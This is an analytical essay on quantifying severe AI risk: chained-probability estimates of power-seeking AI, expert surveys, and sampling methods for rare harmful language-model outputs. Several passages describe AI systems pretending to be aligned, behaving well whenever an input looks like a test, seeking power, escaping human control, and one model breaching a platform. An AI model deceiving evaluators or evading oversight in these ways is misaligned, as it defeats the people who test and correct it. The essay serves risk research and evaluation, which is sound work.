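The low results come from the multiplication. If four stages each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is 1.3%. A later stage can't raise it, because even a probability of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates is right that this skews the distribution towards low values. But the claim that the risk is probably below 3% depends on whose answers he uses. With the experts' answers alone, or with a modified version of the estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, only 35% to 40% of the simulated risks were below 3%.

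### Which average to act on

If the simulated risks represent uncertainty about which risk is the true one, the probability to act on is their arithmetic mean. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The overall chance is then 10%, while the geometric mean is only 4.4%. Now suppose a precaution that costs 5% of the damage would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Someone who relies on the geometric mean would reject it and accept an expected loss of 10% of the damage, twice the cost of the precaution.

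Bates defends his approach with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads, but none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to see none. That average is a number of civilizations, while the question is how likely it is that there are none. Bates's simulation, however, already produces probabilities of catastrophe, so averaging them directly gives the overall probability of catastrophe.

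The arithmetic mean of his simulation should be close to 18.7%, because the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. Bates puts it at perhaps 15%, and a commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post gave 9.7%. Chance variation in 5,000 runs is too small to explain these differences, so the simulation probably processed the answers in a way that the table of averages does not show. All three figures are between six and twelve times the headline figure.

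Geometric means are easier to defend for pooling forecasts from different people. One commenter on the forum version of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* called the geometric mean of the odds a good default for forecasters of similar standing, while noting exceptions and objections from Toby Ord. But each of Bates's 5,000 runs can combine answers from six people rather than represent a single forecaster, so the result may match nobody's opinion.

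The choice of average also determines which forecasters matter most. If Carlsmith and the nine reviewers each multiply their own six numbers, the ten totals have an arithmetic mean of 10.6% and a geometric mean of 1.4%. Removing the philosopher David Thorstad, whose total is about 0.00002%, more than triples the geometric mean to 4.7% but raises the arithmetic mean only to 11.8%. The arithmetic mean depends more on pessimists such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose totals of 44% and 30% make up about 70% of the sum of all ten.

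The median is useful for deciding whether to investigate further. In the example where the true chance is either 1% or 19%, research that revealed which would let people skip the precaution half the time. Their expected cost would fall from 5% of the damage to 3%, so the research would be worth up to 2% of the damage. The median and the share of runs below 3% indicate how likely research is to show that the risk is low. Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and the spread of his results supports this even if 1.6% is the wrong probability to act on.

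### When the same people are pessimistic at every stage

Bates's simulation treats the six answers as independent, so a run can take one answer from an optimist and the next from a pessimist. This lowers the arithmetic mean if respondents who are pessimistic about one stage tend to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose half the respondents put every stage at 30% and the other half put every stage at 90%. The mean probability of all six stages occurring is about 27% if each respondent's answers are kept together, but about 5% if the answers are sampled independently.

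| | Each respondent's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 26.6% | 4.7% |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of results below 3% | 50% | 66% |
| Share of results above 50% | 50% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers reduces the mean by a factor of almost six and nearly eliminates the results above 50%. The geometric mean is the same in both columns because it depends only on the average logarithm at each stage. It therefore can't be used to detect that the simulation has combined pessimists' answers with other people's.

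The estimates from Carlsmith and his nine reviewers show a smaller effect of the same kind. The mean of their own totals is 10.6%, but picking each answer at random from the ten people would give a mean of 5.6%. The sample is small, and several of the ten knew each other's arguments, but the results suggest that assuming independence can roughly halve the estimate.

Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He gives an example of a correlation that would lower the mean rather than raise it. If the easiest way to build AGI is to copy a human brain, AGI becomes more likely, but it may also be easier to align because it starts with human values. An analyst can preserve both correlations that raise the mean and those that lower it, as far as respondents have taken them into account, by multiplying each respondent's answers before combining the results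 across respondents.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Another objection is that an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The objection applies to both Carlsmith's original calculation and the simulation. Carlsmith lists three ways this could bias his estimate.

- People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so put the later ones too low.
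- They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total.
- The catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

Multiplying the probabilities introduces no bias, however many stages there are, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. But if people underestimate every stage, the errors compound. If each estimate is a tenth too low, the total is 27% too low with three stages and 47% too low with six.

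For the multiplication to be valid, the probability of premise 5 must be conditional on AI having already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. In that case, people have probably ignored or mishandled earlier warnings, so they may be worse than average at responding to the next one. Carlsmith says he took this into account when he chose 40%.

In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also argues that failing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things must go wrong. As a check, he shortened the chain to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original estimate. As he concedes, this agreement is weak evidence because he had already worked out the longer version.

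Bates's survey provides a slightly better test. The respondents' direct estimates of the total probability averaged 23.2%, while the product of their average estimates for each stage was 18.7%. Among the experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. But multiplying averages also ignores dependence between each person's answers, which could explain some or all of the difference.

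Comparing each person's direct estimate with the product of their own stage probabilities would distinguish the two explanations. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports on a project that collected both kinds of estimate from more people. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities of his premises. It also asked them directly for the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

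The framing of the question may matter as much as the number of stages. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects that the chain treats safety as the default and asks what must go wrong. He would ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes three achievements, each with a conditional probability of 80%, the chance of success is 51%. People who avoid extreme probabilities would then overestimate the risk. A long chain tends to make its final outcome look unlikely, so it can bias the risk estimate downward if that outcome is catastrophe and upward if it is safety.

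Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur without all six premises being true. The same problem affects Bates's model, which in effect considers only one AGI. If developers built ten, and each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%. In practice the chances would hardly be independent, but people who contain one AGI might still fail to contain the next.

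### A fault tree for loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026, which had not been peer reviewed, uses a more elaborate structure. It joins a fault tree and an event tree into a bow-tie diagram, with the loss of human control over advanced AI in the middle. The left side shows six threats, including AI that rapidly improves itself, AI that pretends to be aligned, and people who deliberately misuse AI. Each threat leads to loss of control only if all of its two or three barriers fail. The right side shows six possible consequences, from damaged infrastructure to extinction, and barriers that could limit the harm. The model covers the period up to 2070.

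For AI that pretends to be aligned, the middle values are

20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

Here 20% is the probability of the threat, and the other numbers are the probabilities that training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques each fail. The results for the six threats add up to 12.4%. Deliberate misuse accounts for about a fifth of this, although Carlsmith and Bates both exclude it. The simulation draws each input from a triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from a low value to a peak at the most likely value, then falls in a straight line until it reaches zero at a high value. The median of 1,000 runs was 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

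The interval is so narrow mainly because the simulation draws the inputs independently, so high and low values largely cancel out. But alignment techniques and limits on computing power are each a barrier against three of the six threats, so an analyst who overrates either one misjudges three threats at once. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the same distributions would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. Even that range would cover only the uncertainty the preprint assigned to its inputs.

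Most of the inputs are rough judgements. For several, according to the preprint, the cited source contains no direct figure and the range is an inference. Other inputs rely on earlier estimates of the total risk, including Ord's 1 in 10 for catastrophe from unaligned AI and a survey median of 10%. Some of the expert estimates that helped to set the inputs are also used in the preprint to support the model, on the grounds that its results agree with them.

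The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if humans lose control, and interprets this as a sign that the later barriers work well. The published formula doesn't support this reading, because it multiplies each consequence's severity by both the probability that its barriers fail and the probability of losing control. With the middle values, the six consequences add up to 14.1 given a loss of control, which is off the scale, and multiplying by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives 1.8. The low figure therefore seems to reflect mostly the 87% chance that humans keep control. The same inputs give about a 3% chance of the consequence that covers human disempowerment and extinction, which is closer to what Carlsmith estimated than the 12.8% is.

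### Asking experts for the total

Analysts can also skip the chain and ask experts for the final probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, did this for 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study like this one, experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. This can clear up misunderstandings about the questions, but it can't correct an error that most of the experts share.

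MIT FutureTech, a research group, published the wording. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. One scenario assumed that organizations and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and another assumed that they would take practical and cost-effective ones.

Without further measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack or weapons development. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at about 21%, followed by concentration of power at 18%. Even with practical measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

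The five-year estimates are much higher than Carlsmith's for half a century, mainly because the experts were judging less extreme events. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses, or met another criterion, such as a global loss of privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold, since it cost about $160 billion according to Carlsmith. The experts could therefore have been thinking of a financial loss in which nobody died, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the 21.5% as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

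An earlier forecasting tournament defined catastrophe much more strictly, as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among experts in the field and 0.01% among superforecasters. By 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Asking directly for the overall probability avoids errors in multiplying the probabilities of each stage, but the answers still depend heavily on whom the researchers ask.

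Adding up the 24 risks would not give a total either, because they overlap. An AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities as well as under weapons. If the 18 highest risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they always occurred together, the chance could be as low as 21.5%.

The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Its width reflects how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, not how uncertain the risk is. With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, even if none of them knew more about AI. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

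### Which parts could be tested

None of these totals has been tested, and most never will be in any useful sense. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% implies a 95% chance of reaching 2070 without such a catastrophe, and his revised estimate implies a little under 90%, so reaching 2070 safely would barely help to choose between them. If the catastrophe did happen, people would no longer be able to use what it showed about the estimates.

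The Delphi estimates can be tested much sooner. If the experts are right and nobody takes further measures, an average of at least two of the 24 risks should reach the catastrophic level by late 2030. Mass deaths and large losses would be easy to see, though people might disagree about whether AI caused them. If none of the risks reached that level, that would be mild evidence that the estimates were too high. It would not refute them, because overlapping risks tend to occur or fail to occur together, and governments may well take new measures before then.

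Some of the intermediate premises are easier to check, especially after analysts divide them further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument into narrower claims, including that AI systems know that they are AI and know whether they are in training or in use, that capable systems develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that such systems then seek power.

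| Premise | What could provide evidence | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems are feasible | Comparisons with the best humans on research, strategy and persuasion | Whether success on a test carries over to real power |
| 2. Strong incentives | Whether buyers prefer AI that plans for itself to narrower tools | Whether demand continues after accidents or new laws |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | Training systems not to seek power, then testing them in unfamiliar situations | Systems that hide their aims; situations that nobody tested |
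| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | Smaller incidents, and how often similar systems cause them | Whether small incidents predict very large ones |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | How quickly people detect and correct smaller failures | Whether they could still do so against far more capable systems |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Almost nothing beforehand | Whether a future run by AI would be bad, which is partly a moral question |

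Carlsmith warns that he did not define the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, so someone would have to make the wording more precise before collecting the evidence. Premise 3, for example, needs a measurable definition of "much harder". Analysts could use incidents such as the 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI model as precursors for premise 4 if they had a sound way to estimate how close each one came to causing far greater damage.

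Bates found that disempowerment, his version of premise 5, was the most informative stage about whether an AGI that escapes control poses a high or a low risk. Experts and other respondents also disagreed most about this stage. If the two published averages are for all respondents and for the experts among them, the estimates were 76% overall and 48% among experts.

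## Rare harmful outputs of language models: from one query to a whole deployment

Most stages on the path to severe harm from AI have never happened, but researchers can directly sample one stage, a language model's response to a dangerous request. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse the request 9,999 times and comply once. Researchers can send the same request 10,000 times, have a judge (usually another language model) mark each answer as harmful or harmless, and count the harmful ones.

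Suppose a model gives a harmful output once in a million queries on average.

| Number of queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). If one in a million led to a harmful output, there would be more than 2,500 harmful outputs a day. At that rate, a test set of 3,000 queries would produce none 99.7% of the time. By the 3/T rule, where T is the number of queries tested, a clean result on 3,000 queries shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to a million harmful outputs in a billion queries.

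An average risk of one in a million per query can mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in a million produces a harmful output every time. Researchers therefore have to consider both which queries people send and how much the answers to each query vary.

### Failures too rare to find

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that is almost always safe but might, when given some rare project description as input, suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. Testers can search for such inputs and train the assistant not to respond badly to them. But they may never find one, and a deceptive system might behave well whenever an input looks like a test. The center therefore wanted to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes it.

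It proposed using the structure inside the network. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong at once, and each is strong for one input in 100. Multiplying gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on three very small language models that always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. For eight kinds of random text, they selected tokens that the models produced with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They computed reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

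The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Another method split the network's internal state for each input into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best overall, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But importance sampling can estimate a probability of zero if its search never finds an input that triggers the token.

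Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often for the rarest tokens on the same benchmark. The method that recombined internal states gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known answers, which a developer would not have in practice. Estimates from Parulekar and Liu's own method were less biased but varied more. They found that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. A developer who most fears missing a danger may prefer estimates that are too high, since an estimate of zero suggests that the failure cannot happen.

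The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. In 2025, it adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. It conjectures that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Jacob Hilton calls this the matching sampling principle in his talk *Low probability estimation*. The center has had some success with wide networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that takes no samples and is substantially more efficient than Monte Carlo. That result covers networks before training, so it doesn't yet provide a way to estimate failures in a trained language model.

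### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Other researchers keep the query fixed and study how the answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models trained to refuse dangerous requests. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and no tricks to get around the refusals. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

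| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have flagged some harmless answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model always refused. But the same judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo. If its error rate is similar for all requests and models, it raises at most about two false alarms per 100,000 answers, too few to explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. But if the true rate of harmful answers were one in 10 million, two false alarms per 100,000 answers would make it look 200 times as high.

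Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with answers from a version of each model that they had altered to make harmful ones more common:

estimated probability = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) ÷ k, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers sampled, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not. The original model gives that answer with probability p(xᵢ) and the altered model with probability q(xᵢ). Researchers can calculate both exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

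Suppose a model can give only three answers to a request.

| Answer | Probability in the original model | Probability in the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

In 500 answers from the altered model, A and B each appear about 50 times. Refusals count as zero, so the estimate is

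(50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002) ÷ 500 = 0.0001

which is the correct probability of a harmful answer, 0.01%. The typical error is about 11%. Direct sampling would need about 860,000 answers for the same precision, and 500 answers from the original model would contain nothing harmful 95% of the time.

Real models can give an enormous number of answers, whose weights vary much more, so importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by a smaller factor. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts when answering harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

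The evidence is weaker at low rates because the reference values came from only 10,000 direct samples. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, these contain about ten harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, they contain about one, and the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the importance sampling estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², a rate at which direct sampling would need around 200 billion answers to find one that was harmful.

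### When the weights mislead

Reweighting fails if the altered model rarely gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often. If another harmful answer, C, has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 0.001% in the altered one, the true probability of harm rises to 0.02%, and C has a weight of 10. A run of 500 answers has a 99.5% chance of missing C, in which case the estimate is about 0.01%, half the true value, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. If C appears once, the estimate jumps to about 2%, which is 100 times too high. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many runs. If the altered model can never give C, no number of samples will reveal it.

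A more strongly altered model produces harmful answers more often, but it also differs more from the original, so the weights vary more. Long answers increase this variation because each weight is a product over all the tokens. A 3% difference per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 7,000 over 300 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit the variation by blending the two models or using the altered one for only part of each answer. To choose the settings, they use a tenth of the requests to estimate which altered model comes closest to the ideal one.

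One warning sign is a low effective sample size, which shows how many equally weighted samples would be worth as much as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example without C, the 100 harmful answers are equivalent to about 74 equally weighted ones, which is their effective size. Once C appears, its weight dominates and the effective size falls to about one. A high effective size does not guarantee a reliable estimate, because a run that misses C also has a high effective size.

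Liu and colleagues retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples.

| Type of request | Rate from direct sampling | Importance sampling estimate | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 31% | 6 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 44% | 5 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 1 |

These errors are large, but harmful answers were too common to test a method meant for rare events well. For disinformation, 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 harmful answers. Only 2.3% of the altered model's answers were harmful, slightly fewer than for the original. The retest therefore suggests that the altered model was poorly chosen, and gives less evidence about how the method performs when harmful answers become more common.

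Liu and colleagues' experiment with a small story-writing model is a better test, because the toxic endings had a probability of only 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for one prompt. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, importance sampling gave an average estimate of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling with the same budget would have had a smaller standard deviation, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, but it would have returned zero in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for importance sampling.

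Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It pauses many unfinished answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The gain on the same prompt was modest, with the best versions needing about half as many samples as direct sampling.

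The alternative has a clearer advantage when someone later widens the definition of harm. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues reused their old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had been adjusted for the more extreme outputs. Most versions of the alternative gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

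Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It estimates a small probability in stages by finding queries that produce fairly extreme answers, searching near them for queries that produce more extreme ones, and multiplying the conditional probabilities from each stage. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long output. But the estimates vary substantially with the random process used to assemble queries from tokens, and the researchers warn against reading the estimates as rates in actual use.

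*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which develops another approach to the problem, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### From a few hundred queries to millions

Similar queries can have very different probabilities of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. A developer therefore needs to know how the risk varies across all the queries that people might send.

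Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a small sample with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For each test query, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert this probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten highest-scoring queries and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives, for example, the elicitation probability that only one query in a million should exceed, which they use as a forecast for the most dangerous of a million queries. Jones and colleagues use a straight line because they assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three patterns that extreme value theory gives for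 the highest values of many distributions.

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. On the straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the remaining magnitude by a third.

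| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest values. If the value for one query in 1,000 were a third as high, the forecast would fall from 6.5% to 1.4% for a million queries and from 45% to 17% for a billion.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models of 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. They also gave the model 100,000 sets of instructions, each assigning it a role such as health assistant, to see which led it to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions.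 The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The errors are average factors, so a factor of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error with the highest ten scores | Error with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
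| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of role instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The method is far better than the baseline, but some of its errors are very large. For the most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

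Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked whether they contained a keyword. The typical error for the most dangerous query in that test was only a factor of 1.5. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates for this purpose.

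Angell and colleagues also made their own forecast, assuming that new queries would have the same spread of risks as the tested ones. It closely matched the results for the remaining queries. But they had split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the risk from requests on new subjects.

The longest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. If one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a test set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a query, and the ten highest scores among ordinary queries contain no information about the trick.

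### New users, longer tasks and actual harm

When these methods work, they estimate the rate of harmful outputs for a particular model and a particular distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for dangerous help, and the model complies with one in 1,000 of those requests. A billion queries then lead to 100 harmful outputs. If a new trick raises the compliance rate to 10% and attracts ten times as many such requests, the number rises to 100,000, although the model has not changed. Even at the original compliance rate, someone who makes 1,000 such requests has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer.

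Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to test. If each action had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, a task with 1,000 actions would have about a 1% chance of including a harmful one. But an agent's actions depend on the results of earlier ones, so one mistake can make the next more likely. Researchers therefore need to sample whole tasks in realistic surroundings.

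Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from every turn, but the variation in the weights would also multiply. If the weights follow a lognormal distribution and typically vary by a factor of two in each turn, one turn reduces the effective sample size by 38%. After 20 independent turns, one effective sample requires about 15,000 conversations.

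A harmful output also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The judge rates how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, not whether the instructions work or whether anyone follows them. Suppose a deployment produces 100 harmful outputs a day, and each has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million of leading to serious harm. Even if the rate of harmful outputs is known exactly, the expected rate of serious harm could be anywhere from once every ten days to once in about 270 years.

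## What carries over to severe AI failures

Researchers can measure how often one language model gives a harmful answer, but they have no record of the disasters those answers could lead to. Reactor and asteroid analysts also have very few disasters on record, yet parts of their estimates have held up well. Whether their methods work for AI depends on which of their advantages AI analysts share.

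The table below compares the four older cases with the two from AI.

| Case | Source of the numbers | Dependence between stages | Stability of the system | Completeness | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Equipment records; experts and simulations for melted fuel | Conditional event trees; one draw for shared failure rates | Decades, with upgrades | Early studies lacked fires, floods and shut-down reactors | Good for components; few accidents; nothing for deaths nearby |
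| Space Shuttle | Tests, flight data, judgement | Event trees for each phase of flight | 30 years, with redesigns | NASA was still adding scenarios late in the program | Two losses in 135 flights |
| Ground beef | Laboratory counts, surveys, one outbreak | One draw for the shared lot | Slow change | One bacterium in one food, by design | Reported cases, partly the same ones used to fit the model |
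| Asteroids | Telescopes and physics; judgement for damage | Simulation of each whole impact | Orbits obey known laws | Milder blast damage added later | Constant for orbits; a few events for damage |
| Loss of control | Judgement at every stage | Conditional wording, but Bates mixed answers at random | Changes with each generation of AI | Catastrophe could bypass the premises | None |
| Harmful outputs | Direct sampling | Whole answers sampled; long tasks mostly untested | Fixed for one model, but users change | Only queries like the test queries | Larger samples, but not actual harm |

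The best-supported numbers describe single stages, such as an asteroid's orbit, a diesel generator's chance of not starting, or one model's rate of harmful answers. Analysts can observe each of these many times, and it changes little between the measurement and the period being predicted. They can also check the result against observations of the sky or maintenance logs, without relying on the risk model. No field has tested its estimates of the final harm this way, because nobody has a series of reactor disasters or city-sized impacts to compare with the calculated deaths.

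Analysts in the older fields have long practice in splitting a problem into stages, measuring the stages they can, and recording how uncertain the others are. AI analysts can borrow these methods, but they can't borrow a proven way to estimate the total.

### Reactor methods adapted to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a framework that keeps this practice. They accept that nobody can assess an AI model like a power grid, by listing its parts, looking up how often each one fails and combining the rates. Their assessors start from four aspects of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it affects. For each aspect, the assessor imagines it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor then writes out a causal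 chain, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. In its simplest form, the calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Assessors choose a likelihood band instead of a single figure. Eight bands run from even odds down to 1 in a trillion, and a ninth covers anything rarer. Severity has six levels, and a table gives a risk level from 0 to 9 for each combination of likelihood and severity. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question".

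Bands prevent false precision, but the uncertainty still multiplies. If each of three steps has a tenfold band, the product spans a factor of 1,000. The framework also keeps the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons. If five assessors are typically off by a factor of three in either direction, the highest of their estimates will usually be three or four times too high, and a larger team would produce an even higher figure.

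Reporting only the highest risk level among many scenarios can understate the overall risk. If 50 independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 5%, but the highest single estimate is still 1 in 1,000. A separate matrix partly makes up for this by counting the scenarios in each band. The risk levels can help a developer decide what to examine next, but they are not probabilities that anyone could test against a record.

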